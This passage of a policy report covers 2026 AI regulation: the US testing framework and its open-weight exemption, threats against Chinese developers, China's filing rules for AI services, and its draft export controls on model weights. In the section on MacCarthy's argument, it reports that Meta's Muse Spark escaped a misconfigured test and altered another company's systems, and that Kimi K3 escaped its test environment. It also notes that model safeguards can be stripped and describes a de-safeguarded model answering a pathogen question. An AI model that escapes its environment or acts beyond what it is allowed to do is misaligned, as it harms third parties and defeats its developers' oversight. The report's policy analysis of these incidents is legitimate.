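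Opus 4.8 was also the closer substitute for some work. On AA-Briefcase, a test of how well models produce business documents, Fable scored 1,587, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM 5.2 scored 1,266, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. These are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. By the usual formula, a model rated d points below another wins a direct comparison with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)).

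Opus 4.8 would therefore beat Fable about 21% of the time, and GLM 5.2 would beat Fable about 14% of the time. On another test, in which models fine-tune smaller ones, GLM 5.2 narrowly beat both Opus 4.8 and Fable. An order that covered every leading closed model would have left customers with a harder choice, and June's data provide little evidence of what they would have done.

Customers also had reason to wait. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access, and Rozenshtein observed within days that both sides wanted a quick settlement. A firm that expects its supplier back in two weeks will not rebuild its products around another model, though it might if the ban were due to last a year.

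The order stopped access to two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones. It did hamper some research, because for two weeks Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Mythos without a licence. Rozenshtein pointed out that these employees might include the people needed to fix the problem. Even so, Anthropic trained its new classifier during the shutdown and released another model, Opus 5, in late July.

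Open developers had no time to catch up. Ramp's economist estimated that open models were a few months behind the best closed ones, and 18 days is too short to train a leading model from scratch. Any models that Z.ai and Moonshot released in June were already in development before the order.

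## The 2026 White House review and the threatened limits on Chinese models

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration set up a review in which American laboratories let the government test their most capable models before release. Officials reportedly exempted open-weight models. In the same weeks, other officials threatened sanctions over the conduct of Moonshot, which was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3.

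### The June executive order

President Trump signed the executive order behind the review on 2 June, ten days before Commerce sent its export order to Anthropic. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to find a way to measure how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for testing the best of them.

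The measuring process is classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, consults other officials and then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
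- choose those partners together with the government, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

Suppose an American laboratory finishes a covered closed model on 1 September and gives the government the full 30 days. Its trusted partners could start using the model on 1 October and the public some time later, so the review would delay the release by only a month or somewhat more. If the laboratory instead planned to publish the weights, and the reported exemption applied, it could upload them on 1 September.

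The EU, California and New York mainly use training compute to decide which models to cover. The executive order uses a model's capabilities instead, so a developer can't get under the threshold by training efficiently or by distilling someone else's model. But a developer can estimate its own training compute, while it has to ask the government how its model did on a classified test. The test also measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

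### How voluntary the review is

The order does not let officials turn the framework into a compulsory licence for developing, publishing or distributing models. A developer that skips the review breaks no law. But officials keep their powers under other laws, and Commerce's letter to Anthropic relied on export law.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order "voluntary in form". Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. OpenAI had delayed its latest models while the administration finished the framework. Conner (2026) calls the system de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model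 Licensing System*.

"De facto licensing" fits the largest closed laboratories, which saw what happened to Anthropic, better than it fits open developers. Export orders mostly can't restrict weights that are already published, so an open developer could skip the review at less risk if it uploaded its weights before Commerce acted. A voluntary review would therefore have put less pressure on open developers to take part, even if officials had not exempted them.

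The administration may still change the arrangement. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. AI companies would have a large say in safety reviews. In August it was unclear whether he wanted to create the regulator under the executive order or through a new law.

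### An exemption nobody has published

The exemption is in the framework, not the order, which does not mention open weights. A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials described the framework to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at a closed meeting hosted by the Office of the National Cyber Director.

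Several newsrooms had accounts of that meeting within about a day. Ramkumar's sources said that the government was asking for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that open-weight models from American companies were exempt. Three people told Dahlkamp and colleagues that the policy would not apply to open models. Guancha relayed a Bloomberg report that officials had told the companies that their Chinese competitors' open-weight models were also exempt. All of these sources were anonymous, and some of the newsrooms may have spoken to the same people. Still, the reports agree on the exemption, so it very probably exists.

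The White House did not plan to publish its AI framework and would give details only to participating companies, according to three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported a month later that few people had seen it and that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its talks. Some developers may therefore be exempt under a clause they have not seen.

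On 9 September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the president to release the framework's text. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), complained that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. Open models are exempt, but their developers still need to know what would end the exemption. Protect Democracy, the non-profit that published *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), had sued on 1 September to obtain the text, the list of participants and the legal basis. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October.

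Without the text, nobody outside the White House can say which models it counts as open. The EU's test is whether the licence is free and whether the developer charges for the model, while the test in American export law is whether people may pass the material on. The White House could have chosen either test or a looser one.

The exemption must also depend on what the developer says it will do, because the government tests a model before release, when no weights are public. A company might sell access to its model for a few weeks and then publish the weights, as Moonshot later did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If an American company planned to do this with a covered model, it is unclear whether it would have to submit the model before the paid release, or what would happen if it then decided not to publish the weights.

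Chinese open models seem to fall outside the review both because they are open and because the government is asking only for American models. According to Ramkumar, a closed Chinese model would be outside it too. The exclusion matters less in practice than it might seem, since a Chinese company is unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model anyway, and the NSA can download and test an open model once its weights are public. The NSA loses only the chance to learn about a dangerous model before its public release.

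Exempt open models might still have to undergo review later if their capabilities jump, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that is based on American media. By then, people would already have copies of any model that revealed the jump.

### The case for the exemption

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, came closest to giving an official reason. He told a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas that the government wanted to support American open-source AI, Guancha reported. He also argued that a formal regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of being finalized.

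Industry had made a longer argument on 24 July in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

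Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a hospital build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They add that customers can keep their own data and avoid depending on a single supplier, and that competition between developers, and between the companies that run their models, lowers prices.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" once they leave the developer's control. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They conclude that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

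The argument about defenders is the strongest, and Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 to investigate the July break-in supports it. The comparison with open-source software is weaker. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026) points out that a programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outsiders therefore can't inspect an open model for flaws as they would a program, though they can test it more freely than a closed one.

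Huxiu also attributed the absence of the leading closed laboratories to their commercial interests, since the signatories were urging customers to use cheaper models wherever possible. That explanation seemed less plausible ten days after 25 July, because OpenAI and Google had signed by then.

The signatories opposed prohibition and "premature restrictions on open models", but they did not ask for an exemption from testing. They praised rigorous evaluation, including red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Someone could sign the letter and still want the NSA to test a very capable open model before its release.

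Another possible defence of the exemption is that open models are not yet dangerous enough to test. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best American models. If so, they would fall below the NSA's threshold, and the exemption would make no difference for now, like the one in the diffusion rule.

When open-weight models will reach the NSA's threshold depends on whether the threshold moves. Leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, according to a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that Uren cites. If the NSA had fixed its threshold at the level of the best closed models in August 2026, open models would reach it between December 2026 and March 2027, assuming the lag holds. If "state of the art" means the best models at any given time, the threshold rises as closed models improve, and open models might stay below it indefinitely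 even as they become much better at hacking.

### MacCarthy's case against it

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the signatories that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks their campaign went too far. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that a company should have to reduce a model's foreseeable risks whether or not it later publishes the weights.

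MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark. Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured a cybersecurity test of version 1.1, a closed model, which let the model get onto the internet. It then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it began selling access to the model. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt 1.2 from the tests that 1.1 should undergo just because its weights would be public.

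The comparison is shaky evidence of how the framework affected Meta. Muse Spark 1.1 went on sale on 9 July, before the framework existed. Ramkumar's sources also thought that Meta's models might not be capable enough for the government to ask for them, so it may not have wanted to test either version. In mid-August, Meta was still only planning the open release.

The comparison works better as a point of principle, which holds whether or not Meta went ahead with the release. The model misbehaved during testing, before any release, so Meta's later decision about the weights could not have affected its behavior. Meta could not recall an open model after publishing it, which is a reason to test the open version more carefully.

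MacCarthy also cites Kimi K3, which researchers said had escaped from its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

One objection to testing an open model's safeguards is that users can remove them, sometimes in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy's account doesn't establish whether the answer would have worked.

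MacCarthy replies that people can also bypass closed models' safeguards, by distillation or fine-tuning. This is only partly convincing, because distillation produces a second model and leaves the first one's safeguards intact. Fine-tuning a closed model usually happens on the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse the job or cut the customer off.

A better reply is that the government should test the open model with its safeguards removed. That would show what a hostile user could do with it while the developer could still decide not to publish. The order's benchmarks are supposed to measure capability, so they would suit such a test quite well.

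MacCarthy wants Congress to make the review permanent and mandatory and to ban models that fail, because tests achieve little if developers can ignore bad results. He would enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies, though it is disputed whether that could work. He would also require every model, foreign or domestic, to pass the tests before entering the American market. The United States could then offer China market access in the AI safety talks that the two governments planned to begin in September. He argues that the United States gave up this leverage and got nothing in return when it exempted open models.

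Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also called for mandatory government review of both open and closed models, according to Guancha. Nearly the whole American technology industry, including Nvidia, opposed him. Anthropic would benefit if open competitors had to bear the same costs, and Nvidia benefits when more people buy chips to run open models.

### Pressure on Chinese developers

While American open developers were winning their exemption, the same administration was threatening Chinese ones. Its main instrument is the Commerce Department's Entity List. American suppliers need a licence, which is hard to get, to sell controlled goods to the foreign organisations on the list. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had then held the listings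 back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services.

Moonshot became the next target in July, after it announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the model's weights on July 27. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of building a platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models". Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", Uren reported. Bessent also raised the possibility of making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Huxiu.

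These measures would affect an open release in different ways:

- An Entity listing would restrict what Americans may supply to Moonshot, such as chips. It would not stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3, and Moonshot could still download American open-weight models, because published weights are generally outside export law.
- Financial sanctions could stop Americans from paying Moonshot for its hosted service or for a commercial licence. The effect on a free copy from another site is less clear.
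- A disclosure rule would let American companies keep using the model but might embarrass them into dropping it.

None of the threatened limits is a ban on the weights. Uren wrote that someone close to the administration had told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for such a ban every three to five months. Uren opposes a ban because Chinese open models are cheap, run on the user's own hardware and have proved useful for cyber defence.

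Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) observes that the government officially objected to fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not to openness. A Chinese company that did the same things but kept its weights secret would presumably face the same penalties. Even within the American industry, people disagree about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3.

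But some people object to all open models, not only Chinese ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who works for OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist," arguing that they discourage investment in frontier development. On this view, free models slow closed laboratories by taking their customers. This objection would apply equally to a free model from Nvidia or Meta, so it gives the government no reason to treat Chinese models differently.

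### What had been adopted by December 2026

The firmest restrictions on Chinese models apply to government use. The first came in early 2025, when Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices. In December 2025 Congress's annual defence act required the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer.

The states were responding to an app that sends users' data to China, a risk that largely disappears when an agency runs the weights on its own computers. The defence act's ban depends on who developed the model, so it would still apply if the Pentagon ran the weights on its own server. None of these bans stops a private company from using DeepSeek's models for ordinary business.

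Up to December 2026, the latest known status of each measure was as follows:

| Measure | Whom it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on testing | Developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| Review framework | Closed American models; open models reportedly exempt | Complete by 1 August 2026, unpublished in mid-October |
| Bans on government use of DeepSeek | Some state governments and the Pentagon | Adopted in 2025 |
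| Entity listing of DeepSeek | DeepSeek and its American suppliers | Approved by a committee in 2025, held back as of June 2026 |
| Sanctions or Entity listing over distillation | Moonshot and those who deal with it | Threatened in July 2026 |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | American companies that use them | Threatened in July 2026 |

In mid-August, MacCarthy still described export controls on Chinese open models as something officials had suggested. The November rule on remote access to chips tightened the limits on Chinese companies, but it applies whether or not they publish their weights.

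The White House had thus exempted American open models from testing while it considered restricting Chinese ones. The review is meant to address hacking, and the threatened restrictions were mostly meant to protect American companies' investments. The developer's nationality hardly affects the risk of hacking. If an American company published an open model as capable as Kimi K3, a criminal who downloaded it and removed its safeguards would get as much help with hacking as Kimi K3 would give, and the government would not have asked to test the model first.

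## China's filing rules for public AI services

China regulates generative AI mainly when someone offers it to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023, have no exemption for open-weight models. But most duties fall on whoever builds a chatbot or other product on the weights.

### Services for the mainland public

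Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The Measures do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, summarises this as an exclusion for research and internal applications.

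This test does not depend on training compute or revenue, so a two-person start-up with a small model is covered from the day it opens a chatbot to the public, while a laboratory training the largest model in China is not covered until it offers the model to someone outside. Offering a model through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests, also counts as providing a service. Under Article 20, the internet regulator can have a service based abroad blocked if it reaches the mainland public and breaks the rules.

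Özcan and colleagues observe that the Measures cover both open and closed models. They add that the Measures deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

### From safety assessment to filing number

Article 17 requires a safety assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". A separate set of rules defines these broadly to include forums, chat rooms, short video, live streaming, the small programs that run inside larger apps, and any other service through which the public can express opinions or be mobilised. This definition probably covers general chatbots.

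In practice, the provider goes through two procedures, which Guangzhou's city government explains in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local firms. In the older one, algorithm filing, the provider has ten working days from starting the service to enter its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a public summary in an online system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

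The second procedure, generative AI filing, is more demanding:

1. The company notifies its provincial cyberspace office and receives a form.
2. It assesses its own data and model, writes a safety report and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company changes the documents or the model and applies again.
4. The provincial office sends the application to the CAC, which carries out its own review and issues a filing number.

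The company also submits its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data. It has to provide some test accounts with its extra moderation on and some with it off, so officials can see how the model answers without that moderation.

Filing works much like a licence for the service, because officials can refuse it and can act against services that skip it. In an article on using DeepSeek and similar models, *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, the lawyers 李 and 徐 report that regulators in Chongqing ordered several sites to stop offering generative AI in the first half of 2024 because they had skipped the assessment or filing. If Beijing wanted to slow the release of new chatbots, the CAC could stop issuing filing numbers.

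If an application directly calls a model that someone else has already filed, through an API "or other means", its provider registers with the local cyberspace office and does not have to submit a safety assessment report. 李 and 徐 conclude that a company running a model only for its own staff currently does not have to file or register.

### What the tests measure

The tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but it is meant to support filing, so applicants have good reason to follow it. Several companies that publish weights helped draft it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax.

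Under the standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a provider samples each source of training data before collecting from it. It may not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters what it has collected, and tests both the data and the finished model:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
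|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

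The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of what it calls socialist core values, such as inciting subversion of state power or harming the national image, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The questions a model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything political. The model must discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

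None of the 31 categories covers help with hacking or biological weapons, so a model could be excellent at breaking into computer networks and still get a filing number. An earlier document by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), did tell providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or create biological weapons, but only as long-term risks.

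The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company whose model fails can't pass by adding a keyword filter and has to retrain the model. If the company also publishes the weights, they include the effects of that retraining. Ito and Takaguchi (2024), in *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲*, tested how often models avoided sensitive questions and concluded that Chinese developers were aiming for political acceptability as well as high benchmark scores, whereas developers elsewhere concentrated on the scores.

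### Whether an upload needs a filing

The Interim Measures do not require a developer to file before publishing weights. The duty to file depends on providing a service, and someone who downloads weights from a repository receives no generated text or images from the developer.

An older rule, China's 2023 provisions on deep synthesis, makes the answer slightly less certain. The provisions cover AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and they apply to "technical supporters" as well as service providers. Both must file their algorithms if the service can influence public opinion, according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Read literally, "technical supporters" includes a laboratory whose weights are used to run someone else's chatbot.

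Counting every developer that publishes weights as a technical supporter seems too broad. A technical supporter has to describe in its filing how it provides its technical service, but a developer that publishes weights has no contract with most users and doesn't know who they are. A laboratory that installs and maintains its open model for a paying customer fits the term much better. Even that laboratory would only have to complete the algorithm filing, not the tests of data and answers.

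ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site that Alibaba co-founded, hosted more than 170,000 open models in April 2026, according to its *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (2026). Six months later, the CAC's list had only 1,245 filed services. The numbers are not directly comparable, because many of the hosted models are small or are variants of one another, but in practice most people who upload a model in China clearly do not file it.

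The standard's section on models that run on a phone shows why the service rules would be a poor fit for a model released only as downloadable weights. The provider has to activate the service through official channels, check the output against keyword lists, keep safety logs and send security updates when the phone is online. A phone maker can do all this because, unlike the developer of open weights, it controls the software around the model.

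### Building on a model that nobody has filed

A firm that offers the public a service built on someone else's open weights is the provider and must file or register the service. The official texts differ on whether the firm may use a base model that nobody has filed.

Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use base models from lawful sources. An open model used in line with its licence would presumably qualify. TC260's 2024 document went further and required providers relying on a third party's base model to use one that had completed filing. The 2025 national standard, which grew out of that document, omits this clause. Neither standard is a law, and the omission doesn't amount to permission, but the published rules no longer seem to contain a flat ban on using unfiled third-party base models.

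The firm still has more work to do if its base model is unfiled. The shorter registration procedure is only for services that call filed models, so the firm has to complete the full filing itself. The standard has assessors look at collection records, contracts and licences for the training data, but a firm that downloaded only the weights can't produce these for the original training run. Full disclosure, like Ai2's for Olmicro, would help with the records, but it wouldn't help if the data failed the 5% test.

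The CAC files services, while developers publish weights in successive versions. If a laboratory filed its chatbot when it ran on one version and a start-up downloads the next, the start-up can't be sure that officials will treat the new version as filed. It is also unclear whether running downloaded weights on one's own server counts as "directly calling" a filed model. The words "or other means" suggest that it can, at least if the firm hasn't changed the model. After substantial fine-tuning, the public is no longer using the model that was filed, so the case for a full filing is stronger.

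Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for registering campus AI projects, asks staff who fine-tune a model whether the original is domestic or foreign, whether they got it as free open source or through a commercial deal, and whether it has a filing number. Staff can answer "no" to the last question, which makes sense because many campus projects never reach the public.

Foreign closed models have been harder to offer in China. Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) reports that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services in China because they lacked the required licences.

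### A laboratory, a start-up and a foreign firm

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou publishes the weights of a language model but runs no service. A start-up in Chengdu downloads them and wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot, and a firm in Brazil does the same for Brazilians.

Under the Interim Measures, the laboratory has nothing to file, but the start-up has to do the full filing because no filed service uses the model. The start-up asks the model 1,000 test questions and finds a listed risk in 130 answers. The pass rate is 87%, so the model fails. After retraining, 60 answers contain a listed risk and the pass rate rises to 94%. But the retrained model refuses 24 of the 300 questions that it should answer, which is 8% when the limit is 5%, so the start-up has to train it again.

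Chinese filing rules do not prevent the Brazilian firm from putting the original weights online the same afternoon, or from retraining the model to discuss subjects the laboratory taught it to avoid.

| Activity | Filing duty in China |
|---|---|
| The laboratory uploads the weights | No generative AI filing |
| The laboratory opens its own chatbot to the mainland public | Full filing |
| The start-up offers the public a chatbot on the unfiled model | Full filing |
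| The start-up instead calls a filed model directly | Registration |
| The start-up uses the chatbot only among its own staff | None |
| The Brazilian firm serves customers in Brazil | None |
| The Brazilian firm opens its chatbot to the mainland public | The Measures apply, and the CAC can have the site blocked |

The start-up thus does most of the work that EU law would assign to the laboratory. If the laboratory later opens its own chatbot and files it, start-ups that call the same model may be able to register instead of filing, so the laboratory's decision affects the costs of firms it has never dealt with.

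Courts can also hold the firm that builds a service responsible for what users do with it. One case was brought against a Hangzhou company that ran an image platform on Stable Diffusion, an open model, not against the model's developer. Users had generated pictures of the Japanese character Ultraman on the platform. 李 and 徐 report that the Hangzhou Internet Court found the company had not infringed copyright directly, since it took no part in uploading or sharing the pictures, but had contributed to the infringement by failing to take reasonable care.

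### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026 China had 1,245 filed generative AI services and 955 registered applications, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies therefore completed 497 filings and 520 registrations in ten months. Ito and Takaguchi counted only 117 filed models at the end of March 2024.

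The CAC's notice does not separate open models from closed ones. Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot all have filed services and publish weights, so open models are certainly included, but the totals don't show their share. A researcher could estimate it from the applications, because the CAC requires each one to display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, either in a prominent place or on its product page.

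Many services seem to have launched without the right paperwork or broken other rules. In the first phase of a clean-up campaign, the CAC's parent body dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). That is over eleven times the number of filed services.

### Later rules and proposals

Labelling is the clearest binding addition. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content in many settings and a hidden one in the file's data, following the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025. These rules apply to companies already covered by the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI services, so they too depend on whether a company provides a service. The start-up in Chengdu would have to label its output, but the laboratory would have no labelling duty merely for publishing weights.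 California, by contrast, gives the developer of an image generator duties towards people who license it. The Chinese rules also forbid anyone to remove labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so, which could affect a developer who publishes software made for that purpose.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is also binding. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, computing infrastructure and safety supervision, but it does not exempt open-source developers or give them separate duties.

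Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, addresses open models more directly. It warns that defects in an open-source base model can spread to the products that others build on it. The framework is only guidance, so it gives officials no power to stop a release.

Two groups of legal scholars have proposed lighter treatment for free, open-source AI. One of them, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, drafted a model AI law. Its 2024 version would free people who give away open-source components from liability if they clearly explain what the components do and what the risks are. Someone who gives away a complete open-source AI system could get reduced liability, or none, if they show that they had proper compliance and safety measures.

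These drafts have no legal force. Merits & Tree noted that China still lacks a general AI law, although in July 2026 its planning agency called for faster work on one. Publishing weights does not currently require a filing, so the proposals would help developers mainly if someone sued them over harm done with their model, or if a general AI law introduced duties for models as well as services.

| Text | Binding? | Effect on publishing weights |
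|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Yes | No filing for the upload alone |
| Deep synthesis provisions, 2023 | Yes | Possible algorithm filing for technical supporters |
| TC260 document, 2024 | No | Told service providers to use filed base models |
| National standard GB/T 45654, 2025 | Recommended, but supports filing | Tests apply to services |
| Labelling rules and GB 45438, 2025 | Yes | Duty falls mainly on services |
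| Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | No | Warns about defects spreading |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Yes | No specific duty or exemption |
| Scholars' draft AI laws | No | Would reduce duties or liability |

### Openness and political control

Publishing a model does not trigger China's filing duty, and President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks this one line is not enough to conclude that China's rules favour openness. Xi's next point was about security and keeping AI controllable, and the Interim Measures commit the state to giving development and security equal weight. The phrase about openness also dates back to a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed.

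The drafters wanted to control what the mainland public reads and sees, and regulating services is enough for that. This seems a likelier reason for tying the rules to services than a wish to favour open developers.

The Chinese government can still exert political control over open weights without a rule about publishing them. Most leading Chinese open developers also run chatbots in China, and a company that needs a filing number for its chatbot has a strong incentive to train the underlying model to pass. Training a second, uncensored model for release abroad would be expensive. The CAC can also delay or refuse a company's filing because it dislikes something else the company has published. A laboratory with no public service in China, like the one in Hangzhou, is less exposed to this pressure.

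Webster goes further, saying Beijing could stop a company from releasing weights "through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since all three came out. The first claim is very plausible, given how much Chinese companies depend on official goodwill. The inference is weaker, because officials may not have examined every model before its release. Informal pressure is also hard to observe from outside. When a company quietly drops a planned release, there is no public order, so few cases would be known whether such pressure was rare or common.

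Beijing has reasons not to restrict open releases. Webster argues that they have put Chinese technology into products around the world and help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies that are short of chips, since other firms can supply the computing power to serve users. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts.

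Models' hacking abilities could change China's approach to open releases. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might decide, as the United States had with some models, that the most capable ones are too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. Webster also considers this possible. The filing procedure would be poorly suited to such a decision because it does not test hacking ability and usually starts only when someone opens a service. Officials would need a rule that applies before the weights are uploaded, and the closest so far is China's 2026 draft controls on exporting model weights.

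## China's 2026 draft controls on exporting model weights

In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on the technology behind the country's largest and most capable AI models. The controls would not cover weights that are already public, and officials promise almost automatic licences for new open releases. But a developer would probably have to go to the government before publishing such a model, which China's filing rules for chatbots don't require. The controls were only a draft, but the ministries also introduced a duty to register exports, which took effect immediately.

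### The summer talks

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. The ideas under discussion ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report of 7 July, adds that the limits might cover open-weight models as well as closed ones.

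Officials also asked AI and chip firms how to prevent Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. They discussed limits on transferring important training data. RANE also mentions the ideas of restricting funding for AI start-ups and making it a national-security offence to steal or leak a Chinese developer's model technology.

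*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Southern Window, argues that the case of the start-up Manus pushed the government to define in advance which technologies it wanted to keep. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. It moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said the deal was off.

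The draft treats open releases more leniently than private transfers. A government that mainly feared losing technology might restrict open releases first, because publishing a model's weights lets companies such as Meta get them for free.

### A draft and a duty already in force

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it (Ministry of Commerce Announcement No. 48 of 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

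The public could comment until 15 November. The additions and their licence requirement are not binding until the ministries adopt the revised catalogue and it takes effect. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. It is unclear whether the ministries have finalised the catalogue since the comment period ended.

The registration duty has applied since 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register on the ministry's website if they are:

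- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- licensing technology from China for use abroad;
- coming under the ownership or control of a foreign entity;
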